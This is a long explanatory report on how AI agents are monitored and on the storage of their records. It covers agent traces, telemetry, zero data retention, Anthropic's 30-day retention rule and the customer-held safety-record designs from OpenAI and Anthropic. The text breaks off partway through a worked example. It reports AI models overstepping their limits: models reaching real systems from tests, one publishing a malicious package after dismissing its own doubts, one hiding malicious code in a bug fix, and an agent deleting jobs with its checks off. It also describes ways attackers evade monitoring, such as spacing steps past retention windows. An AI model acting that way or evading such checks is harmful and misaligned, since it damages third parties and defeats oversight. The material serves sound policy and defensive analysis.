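# When Monitoring AI Agents Creates Security Risks and Operators Want It Removed

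## What monitoring an AI agent records, and how the record becomes a risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It opens files, runs commands and queries other services, and each result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and sort documents, often with nobody watching each step. The provider is the company that develops the model or serves it to others. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, is the organisation that runs the agent for its own work or for its customers.

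An operator may need to find out why an agent deleted a database table, or who told it to. A provider wants to catch customers who use its model to break into computers. Both rely on monitoring channels, meaning any record or connection through which someone can see or affect what an agent does. Examples include stored prompts, command logs, feeds of usage statistics and remote off switches.

Every such channel also adds to the operator's attack surface, the points where an attacker could enter a system or take data from it. Courts and competitors may want the same records as the security team. So some operators ask their provider to store less, and some choose setups that nobody outside can observe. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on which record is involved, because one request to an AI system can leave copies in several places, with different readers and expiry dates.

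### One request, several records

Suppose a developer at a bank asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a payments test fails. The agent lists the project's files, runs the test, reads the error and opens a configuration file that contains a database password.

The fullest record is the agent trace, a step-by-step log of the run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code writes it to the developer's own machine as plain text. According to Anthropic's documentation, anything that passes through a tool goes into the file, including file contents and command output, so the password is now in the trace. Only the operating system's file permissions protect it, so any malicious program running under the developer's account can read it. Claude Code deletes most traces after 30 days by default, but users can change that. The software developer Willison (2025)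 had 379 MB of them and published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years.

The bank's security team cannot inspect every laptop in person, so it collects telemetry, which is data that software automatically sends to its maker or another party about how it is being used. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for this data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still a draft in development, sets out what a program should record when it calls a model. By default, the program records the type of operation, the model's name, the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), any error, and the name of each tool. The chat history, the system instructions, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in, and most of these fields carry a warning about sensitive information. With those defaults, the bank can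 see that its agent read some files and ran some commands, but not which ones.

Claude Code is similarly cautious by default. The export is off until an operator configures it, and the events then record the length of each prompt but not its text. They also omit responses, tool arguments and file contents, which leaves investigators little to work with. To find out who had the agent run a particular command, a team has to switch on the tool details, which Anthropic warns can be as sensitive as the session itself. The defaults in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are a little looser. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the export is off and prompts are redacted, but once an operator turns the export on, the event for each tool result includes a snippet of the output, which may contain the password if a command prints it. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that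 the export from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, includes full details automatically.

Anyone who can open the bank's collector can read these logs, and the bank decides how long to keep them. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content such as prompts separately and putting only a reference in the log, so that an engineer checking response times has no access to the prompts.

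Operators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use the company's Compliance API to retrieve the prompts, responses and tool-call content of local Claude Code sessions, together with the user's verified identity, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. These transcripts are stored for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, while the copy on the laptop may be gone after a month.

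Outside suppliers can hold copies too. A bank that builds its own agents may trace their errors with an analytics service such as Sentry. Sentry's *Data Privacy* states that its agent integrations collect prompts, instructions, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. In versions of its software kit before 3.0, Sentry treated this content as personal data and left it out unless the developer asked for it. Its standard filters remove email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and one type of access token. They leave the rest to keep conversations readable, so they would not remove an ordinary database password.

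Requests may also pass through a gateway, which is software that relays them between the agent and the provider, for example to control costs or switch between models. The gateway has to handle the full text, and if it also logs that text, its operator holds about as much as the provider does. How long a supplier keeps any of this depends on its terms.

When the request reaches the provider, automated classifiers check it for misuse. Single-request screening checks each request on its own, with no stored history. Cross-request monitoring checks many requests together, over time or across accounts, so it needs stored records. Anthropic deletes commercial customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days as a rule, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows up to two years for content that its classifiers flag as a violation, and up to seven years for the classifiers'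 scores. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Much of the review is automated, and under the scheme in Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, a customer gets a log entry when an Anthropic reviewer opens its content manually, but not when a classifier processes it.

The bank can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. Some features also require storage. If the bank runs its agent on Anthropic's hosted service, the transcripts stay until the bank deletes them. Anthropic's system does not block ZDR customers from using such features, so a developer can use one without noticing that ZDR does not cover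 it. ZDR is also not normally available for Anthropic's most capable models, for which the company has required 30 days' retention since June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

A bank that doesn't want its data to pass through a provider can choose an on-premise deployment, which means running the model or agent on hardware it controls. It can also use an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Buying the model through another company doesn't necessarily stop all data from reaching the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code turns off its usage metrics and error reports by default when it reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. But it still sends a site's hostname to Anthropic before fetching a web page, to check it against a list of unsafe sites. The bank can disable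 this check, in which case the agent fetches pages without consulting the list.

### Why agents make the records more dangerous

An agent's trace records whatever the agent encounters during its task, such as source code, credentials, customer records and internal error messages. A person typing into a chatbot chooses what to reveal, but the developer in the example never typed the password and may not have known that the agent would open that file.

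Agents then multiply the copies by resending the conversation with every model call, because the model keeps no memory of earlier calls. The request bodies that Anthropic lets operators log contain the system prompt, every earlier turn and the tool results. If an agent reads a password at its fourth step, it sends the password again at every later step until it trims its history. Any gateway or log that keeps whole requests will hold many copies of the password.

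Filters help only with secrets in a recognisable format. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a session with Anthropic after a satisfaction survey, the software removes keys and tokens that match known patterns, but Anthropic notes that it uploads source code and file contents as they are. The bank can change a leaked password to make every copy useless, but it can't do the same for leaked source code or customer data.

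### Disclosure, entry and outside control

Operators who object to monitoring often speak of "logging" or "security" in general, and run together dangers that need different remedies.

Disclosure is the risk that someone steals the records, subpoenas them, or reads them from outside without the operator's consent. A thief who copies the transcript folder from the developer's laptop also gets the database password. The risk grows with the number of places that store the trace and how long they keep it.

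Entry is the danger that the monitoring software gives an attacker a way in, which can exist even when no data has been stored. Suppose the bank's developer uses Codex to open a code project that an attacker has published with a settings file inside. If that file could change the telemetry settings, it could make the developer's machine run a command the attacker chose. OpenAI prevents this by having Codex ignore telemetry and notification settings in project files. Anthropic has Claude Code ignore a project's attempts to turn on or redirect the export, although a project can still turn it off unless the operator has locked the setting. An attacker could also get in through a malicious update to a supplier's logging library.

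Outside control is the danger that the channel lets someone else alter or stop the system. Providers act on what they find through monitoring. If a classifier mistakes the bank's own security tests for an attack and the provider suspends the account, every agent on that account stops, perhaps partway through a job. This can happen without any theft or hacking, and the provider may be acting within its contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a supposed kill switch concerned this danger.

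Encrypting the logs reduces disclosure but doesn't change how much control outsiders have. Deleting the logs sooner doesn't stop intruders from getting in through the software that made them, because that software is still running.

### Removing storage, access or the recording itself

An operator who wants less exposure can stop storing the record, remove outside access to it, or stop recording. People describe all of these as "turning off monitoring", but only stopping the recording necessarily ends oversight.

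ZDR removes storage at the provider. Classifiers can still screen each request as it passes, but monitoring across requests suffers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually and can miss users who repeatedly probe the safeguards, accounts that work together, and an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. If the bank keeps its own traces, it could catch the runaway agent itself, since the traces include every step. Only the provider is in a position to detect coordination with other customers' accounts.

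Removing outside access keeps the record but lets only the operator open it. The bank might send its telemetry only to a collector inside its own network, or it might hold a customer-managed key, an encryption key that lets it withdraw the provider's ability to decrypt. OpenAI's announcement previews a similar design, in which automated systems search the customer's stored content for patterns and OpenAI's staff receive only a limited warning signal.

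Oversight can still work when only the operator can open the records, on two conditions. First, someone at the operator has to review them. Claude Code, for instance, emits only raw events, and Anthropic leaves it to the operator's own security software to detect anomalies and link sessions. Second, the operator has to be honest. A bank has good reason to investigate an agent that damages its systems, but a customer who is using the model to attack somebody else does not, so records that only this customer can open will not protect the victim.

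Claude Code has a setting that stops it from writing transcripts at all. On an ordinary laptop, this removes one of several copies, and the provider's screening continues. But if the bank also runs its model on-premise, exports no telemetry and keeps no logs, nobody can check afterwards what the agent did. A developer who approves each command still sees it at the time, but nobody can review the approval later, compare it with last month's, or trace an error to the step that caused it. If the payments system shows wrong balances a week later, the bank will have to work out the agent's part from the database's logs, assuming it kept them.

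## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the customers who refused it

Before June 2026, a business that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) with Anthropic could expect the agreement to cover each new Claude model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and began keeping that model's prompts and outputs for 30 days. By the next day, Microsoft was reportedly restricting its employees' use of the model, and a testing organisation later declined to run its benchmark on Fable 5. By late August, Anthropic was preparing a replacement for the rule.

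### What changed on 9 June

The rule initially applied to two models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. The rule also applies to later models of similar capability once Anthropic designates them.

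The rule applied on every platform, so customers could not avoid it by buying Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says data retained on Amazon's or Google's cloud stays there. Consumers and most businesses noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule did affect organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, using a Mythos-class model voids such an agreement for that traffic, and there is no opt-out. The agreement still covered older models. To use Fable 5, an organisation had to turn on retention for a particular workspace (a subdivision of its account), and its other workspaces kept ZDR.

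By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path. Anthropic gives a flag from the automated systems as an example of a reason to open one, so there may be others. The system records each access in a log that the reviewer can't suppress or change, and that Anthropic calls tamper-proof. But the log is Anthropic's own, and only eligible customers can add their own access records or a customer-managed key.

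Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep it or its systems have flagged it. Flagged data is subject to Anthropic's usual two-year limit. The ordinary period is slightly unclear because Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum, while GitHub (2026), which offers Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, tells customers that Anthropic keeps the data for up to 30 days.

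Under ZDR, Anthropic already kept classifier results and flagged sessions, so the rule added the text of unflagged requests. For a law-abiding customer, that is nearly everything it sends, including the source code and client files its agents read.

### Why Anthropic wanted the text

Anthropic argues roughly that some attacks look innocent when a classifier checks one request at a time, and that recognising them takes a stored record of many requests. Once a model is good enough at hacking, Anthropic reasons, missing such an attack does enough harm to justify storing the requests of customers who have done nothing wrong.

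OpenAI agrees with much of this, though not necessarily with Anthropic's rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Network administrators often ask each of these questions, and only the combination is suspicious.

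Some of Anthropic's examples support keeping the text of prompts better than others. Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through, is a weak example. The attack spans many requests, but most of the variations presumably fail, so a running count of refusals and classifier hits might expose the attacker without anyone storing the prompts.

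Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse by people who had taken over business customers' accounts. Software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a long code that works like a password, and anyone who holds the key can send requests in its owner's name. Each request a thief sends may be one that the owner's security staff could plausibly have sent, so the provider can spot the thief only by comparing the requests with a record of how the owner normally behaves.

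The owner often can't keep that record alone. If someone steals a key from the bank in the earlier example, the thief's requests go straight from the thief's computer to Anthropic, bypassing the developers' laptops and the bank's telemetry. The bank may notice only a larger bill. Comparing activity across accounts can also help. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. The hacktivist collected exposed API keys and rotated requests among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

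The provider could keep only a short summary of each request, or just a score, which would leave much less of value for a thief to steal. But a score reflects only the classifier running at the time, and there is no score if none was running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own report, describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic handled traffic from its human-feedback vendors, whose workers interact with its models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so there were no scores to review later.

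Anthropic ran a newer classifier over the transcripts it had retained. The classifier flagged 62 conversations that were not part of authorised attempts to break the safeguards, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also revised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Without the transcripts, it could have done little more than guess. But a 30-day retention period would have covered only the last of those eleven months.

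The need for stored text also doesn't determine who should hold it. Anthropic's replacement scheme puts the records in the customer's own cloud account, so the company no longer thinks it has to hold them itself.

The remaining claim is that the newest models make a missed attack especially harmful. Some support comes from a test that went wrong. In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed. According to ai.rud.is, models took 19 unprompted actions against real targets on the internet across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to make the change look approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the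 institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The test shows what such a model can do if its safeguards fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

The documented misuse involved different models. All the cyber operations in the September threat report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may not have had enough time. Fable 5 was available for only three days before Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June, in a dispute involving the US government, and it did not return until 1 July. Anthropic still offers ZDR on older models, including some from the families that it caught criminals using. In several of these cases the criminals were using other companies' keys, which weakens the possible reply that companies with ZDR agreements are rarely criminals.

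### Seven days or thirty: an illustration

A hypothetical example shows the benefit of keeping records longer. Suppose a firm sends 200,000 requests a day. At any time, 6 million records are available under 30-day retention and 1.4 million under seven-day retention. Now suppose someone with a stolen key carries out an attack in five steps, on days 1, 4, 9, 15 and 22, and each step looks like routine work.

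With 30 days of records, the store holds all five steps from day 22 through day 30, after which the first expires. A seven-day window never contains more than two. Days 1 to 7 include the steps on days 1 and 4, days 4 to 10 include those on days 4 and 9, and days 9 to 15 include those on days 9 and 15. The step on day 22 is always alone, because a window covering both day 15 and day 22 would have to be eight days long.

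The longer window has drawbacks. A thief who copies the whole store gets more than four times as many records. The monitoring system has to connect five requests among the 4.4 million that the firm sends over those 22 days. And since Anthropic publishes the retention period, an attacker can plan around it by waiting ten days between steps, so that no 30-day window contains more than three of them.

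Seven days might also be enough in practice. If the first two steps together already look suspicious, the system can flag them on day 4, and Anthropic may keep flagged records for much longer than 30 days. So the choice between a week and a month depends on how many steps a monitor has to check before it can tell an attack from ordinary work. Anthropic's help page for the rule has no figures on this and no explanation of why the period is 30 days.

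### What stored records have revealed

The most direct evidence for the rule comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or clients, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The ai.rud.is account includes no exact number and no details of any individual attack.

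Most of the detail in the September threat report is about the attackers. One case involves a group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha and included two undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, along with several government agencies. They extracted students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

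The group's methods support the case for cross-request monitoring. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents. Separate workstreams looked for flaws in security products, scouted government networks and wrote malware. Target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions carried over from one session to the next. Investigators almost certainly needed stored records from many sessions to describe these links. But Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the group. It may have been a pattern across requests, or a single request blatant enough for a classifier to catch.

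In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude for autonomous attacks. When Anthropic discussed the campaign again in September, it said that many other attackers had since adopted the same methods but, as in the other case, did not say how it had detected the campaign. Neither case, as described there, shows that retained logs led to the discovery.

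Anthropic found at least one operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't say whether the owners of those keys had ZDR. If they did, the delays in stopping these attacks support the retention rule. Otherwise, Anthropic had the records, but they weren't enough to stop the attacks quickly.

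Anthropic discovered the incidents it reported on 30 July by searching stored records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and it reviewed 141,006 runs. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

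In each test, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company supplying the test environment. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

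Without the transcripts, these break-ins might have stayed unknown. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had not detected anything. The transcripts also helped to explain the behaviour, which a network log could hardly have done. Mythos 5's recorded reasoning included the point that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. The reasoning then dismissed this concern, partly by treating the computer's 2026 date as a sign that the scene was staged.

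The July incidents, though, support the June rule less than they seem to. The evidence came from Anthropic's own test logs, not customers' prompts, and nobody outside the company had to give anything up for those logs to exist. The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for at least 85 days. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the evidence of the April incidents would have been gone by the end of May.

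Anthropic had also left the records unread, and it noticed nothing until trouble at a competitor prompted it to look. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites this against the company's assurance that its monitoring would show if its models were misbehaving. Anthropic concedes that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that were also unmonitored and had their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed because the jobs were gone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but admits it can't confirm this. With records, someone could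 have checked the agent's commands and perhaps its stated reasons.

### How well Anthropic watches what it stores

According to the risk report, Anthropic's automated monitors of internal AI traffic read all the extended reasoning from the most common agent software, a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, and 0.2% of other traffic that uses tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) all occurred in this last category, according to ai.rud.is. After a second stage of filtering, about 50 agent runs a week reach human reviewers.

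A staff member at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat this monitoring from the inside. They found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which grew out of a pilot METR ran over roughly the same period, looked at the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

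According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also concedes in the risk report that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents inside the company and that there are simple ways to disable it. The details appear only in an unredacted version, because Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it means customers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

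These weaknesses are in how Anthropic monitors agents inside the company. Scanning customers' prompts for misuse is a different job, and Anthropic may well be better at it. But customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were being asked to accept a definite exposure in return for detection whose quality they couldn't measure, and those weaknesses give them some reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's assurances.

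### The customers who refused

Microsoft's restriction became public almost at once. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the retention terms. The worry was about customer data and confidential information. Okemwa, in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, adds the more specific fear that if Anthropic's systems flagged something a Microsoft employee had sent, a rival company might gain access to it during an investigation.

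TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) stresses that Microsoft's restriction was not an outright ban. The retention rule may not have been the company's only motive. It had announced that its employees' Claude Code licences would end on 30 June, and it was steering staff towards a competing product from its subsidiary GitHub.

Microsoft continued to sell access to the model. GitHub launched Fable 5 in Copilot with the model off by default, and administrators who turn it on acknowledge the retention requirement. Microsoft also offers Fable 5 as an optional preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It warns customers that the model's provider controls how the data is stored and that processing may happen outside their region.

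These positions can be reconciled. Microsoft leaves the decision to each customer when it acts as a reseller, but as an operator it had to decide about its own source code and the information it holds for others. Still, an administrator who came across the Fable 5 switch in Copilot that week faced much the same question that Microsoft's lawyers had not yet answered for their own company.

The ARC Prize Foundation had the narrower problem of protecting its test questions. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles that developers use to compare their models, and the scores mean little if a model has seen the questions before. The foundation keeps some puzzles private, but it has to send them to the provider to test a commercial model, so it requires a ZDR agreement with every provider it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified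 tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could run them without handing over the questions.

Anthropic promises not to train on the retained data, so the foundation's questions might have been safe. But the foundation would have had to trust that promise, and an exposed set of questions is harder to replace than a bank's password. The decision also meant that a rule intended for oversight left the public without an independent measurement of a leading model.

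Law firms, hospitals and banks have duties to other people that a provider's good security doesn't fulfill. Lutkus (2026) warned them in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* about the loss of zero data retention (ZDR) before they put another sensitive document into Fable 5. When the model returned on 1 July, an update to the article said the warning still applied.

Anthropic later described what more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks, had told it. If a new supplier stores their data, these firms have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts, and they have internal rules for storing and auditing the data. For many, regulations also limit who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal papers or drug safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer who opens a flagged conversation might not be permitted to read it, however carefully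 the system logs the access. The firms wanted their own trained staff to review flagged conversations.

By this account, most of these customers accepted that someone should look for patterns across requests, but objected to where the records would be stored and who would read them. The account comes from the announcement of a product built to meet those objections, so it may understate how many customers disliked the scanning itself.

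The number of businesses that turned the model down is hard to determine. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many did but gives no figure, and the model's absence for most of June would have reduced its use even without refusals. A business that refused could stay on an older Claude model under ZDR, but it went without Fable 5's abilities, and Anthropic still had no lasting record of its unflagged requests.

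In its August risk report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's willingness to take those risks suggests that it probably believed its own argument, but doesn't show how many attacks the stored records would catch. Competitors did not follow. Within days, OpenAI reaffirmed zero data retention for approved business customers and previewed its own way of finding patterns across requests.

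The same risk report called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Yet when Anthropic announced its replacement scheme, it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the scheme was ready. It thereby accepted that for several months it would have little ability to look back across those customers' requests. Anthropic may have judged that large companies with their own security teams were unlikely to misuse the model. That doesn't help much with stolen keys, since large companies have many keys that attackers could steal.

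## Safety records held by the customer: the OpenAI and Anthropic designs

In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a design for customers who could accept automated monitoring but didn't want the provider to store their text or let its staff read it. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account for about a month, and the provider's software searches them without showing any text to the provider's employees.

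OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the EFS public beta on 24 November. The two seem to differ in how much text they store and in whether the provider learns of an alert, although they sounded nearly identical in the announcements.

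### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide. Classifiers still check each request on its own. If a classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage account with Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer has to set up the account so that nothing deletes it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a note of where the record is, but no copy.

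OpenAI's software can then examine related records together. If it finds a pattern that looks like misuse, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using the information in its own systems. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and can choose to share records in support.

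Whether OpenAI's staff could open a record depends on the encryption keys. Customer-managed keys usually work in two layers. In OpenAI's general key-management service, OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content, and the customer's key system holds a master key that protects the data key. To read anything, OpenAI's software must request decryption from the customer's system. It can do so only after the customer has recognised OpenAI's identity, written an access policy and assigned that identity to the policy. OpenAI doesn't need to know how or where the customer keeps the master key. If the customer withdraws permission, the requests fail, and OpenAI can't open anything it hasn't already decrypted.

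Private Safety Processing probably works similarly. Convective reports that when a customer turns on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. That wording implies that customer keys are optional. Without them, the main barrier would be that the record is in the customer's storage account.

OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to move particular customers to one of two less private arrangements for particular models. Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI keeps encrypted records on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI's staff can read content that the classifiers have flagged. So approval for zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't guarantee it for every future model. Whatever the arrangement, OpenAI keeps any image that its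 classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic. Anthropic says the systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials.

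When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's security team can collect the case from its own cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software it already uses to gather security alerts. The case may concern a person misusing the model, or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

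The prompts and outputs themselves go to the customer's storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, which suggests that a copy exists briefly beforehand. Before the beta, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day retention requirement would stay, while The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if customers must keep the records for at least 30 days but may keep them longer.

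Anthropic has made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options. A company could therefore exclude Anthropic's human reviewers and still leave its data with Anthropic. This may suit a firm that worries about who reads its documents but doesn't want to run another data store.

The arrangement also disables some features. Under EFS zero retention, Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run sessions, and its batch service, which processes large jobs in the background, accepts no new jobs. With a customer-managed key, the newest models also lose structured outputs, which make a model reply in a fixed data format. Other features still work but are not covered by zero retention. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool use code execution by default, and Anthropic may keep data from the code-execution containers for up to 30 days. A developer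 has to turn off one setting for zero retention to cover web searches again.

Who runs the checks depends on where the customer buys Claude. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. If the customer buys directly from Anthropic, or uses the versions that Anthropic runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, Anthropic handles the data. Support for Microsoft's cloud was not yet available when the beta began.

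### Where the designs differ

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the store | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy picks | Apparently all prompts and outputs on the covered models |
| Storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Azure account | Customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage account; Azure support to follow |
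| Keys | Customer can add its own, and OpenAI's key alone is then not enough | Customer can use its own |
| Review by the provider's staff | None, except for images that may show child sexual abuse | None, according to the beta's terms |
| Content of the alert | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer, without prompts or responses |
| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI, using the signal; the customer can appeal | The customer follows up the alert; Anthropic's role after an EFS alert is unclear |
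| Legal exceptions | Suspected child abuse images; longer retention of abuse logs where the law requires it | Any data the law requires Anthropic to keep |
| Who pays | Presumably the customer, for storage in its own account | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer's cloud company bills for storage, reads, writes and data transfer |

One of Anthropic's exceptions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Its documentation allows the company to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the US law on health records), and the same page now lists EFS as a ZDR arrangement. But if Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has moved, and none of its staff may read the content, it's unclear what it would be keeping. The sentence may date from the older form of ZDR, but a bank's lawyers would want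 Anthropic to confirm that in writing.

Of the differences between the two designs, what each company's system stores has the largest effect on what the monitoring can find. OpenAI's system stores a request if a classifier refers it, but the classifier is least likely to refer the harmless-looking requests that cross-request monitoring is meant to connect. Requests it doesn't refer are stored only if the sampling policy selects them.

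If the policy picked 5% of requests at random, the hypothetical firm from the previous section, with 200,000 requests a day, would have 300,000 records in its store after 30 days instead of the 6 million it would have if it kept everything, so a thief would get far less. But the store would have only a one in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) of containing both halves of a two-request attack. OpenAI could improve those odds by having its classifiers refer anything even faintly relevant to hacking, or by sampling whole sessions or accounts instead of single requests. Convective doesn't give the sampling rate or the referral threshold, which largely determine whether the system can do what OpenAI built it for.

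Anthropic's approach avoids the problem but requires storing much more data. Agents increase the amount further because they resend the conversation with every call. If each of an agent's 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the requests add up to about 5 million. Unless the system removes the duplicates, the customer pays to store all 5 million tokens and pays again when the monitoring software reads them.

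### One alert, from two requests to an investigation

Suppose someone asks a model about a software weakness and, in a later conversation, about remote access. Both requests arrive with an API key belonging to the bank, which uses OpenAI's models under ZDR with Private Safety Processing.

The first request, on a Monday, is about which versions of a file-transfer program have a known flaw. OpenAI's classifiers let it through because administrators often ask such questions, but one classifier refers it because it concerns an exploitable weakness. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the bank's storage, and OpenAI adds an entry to its index.

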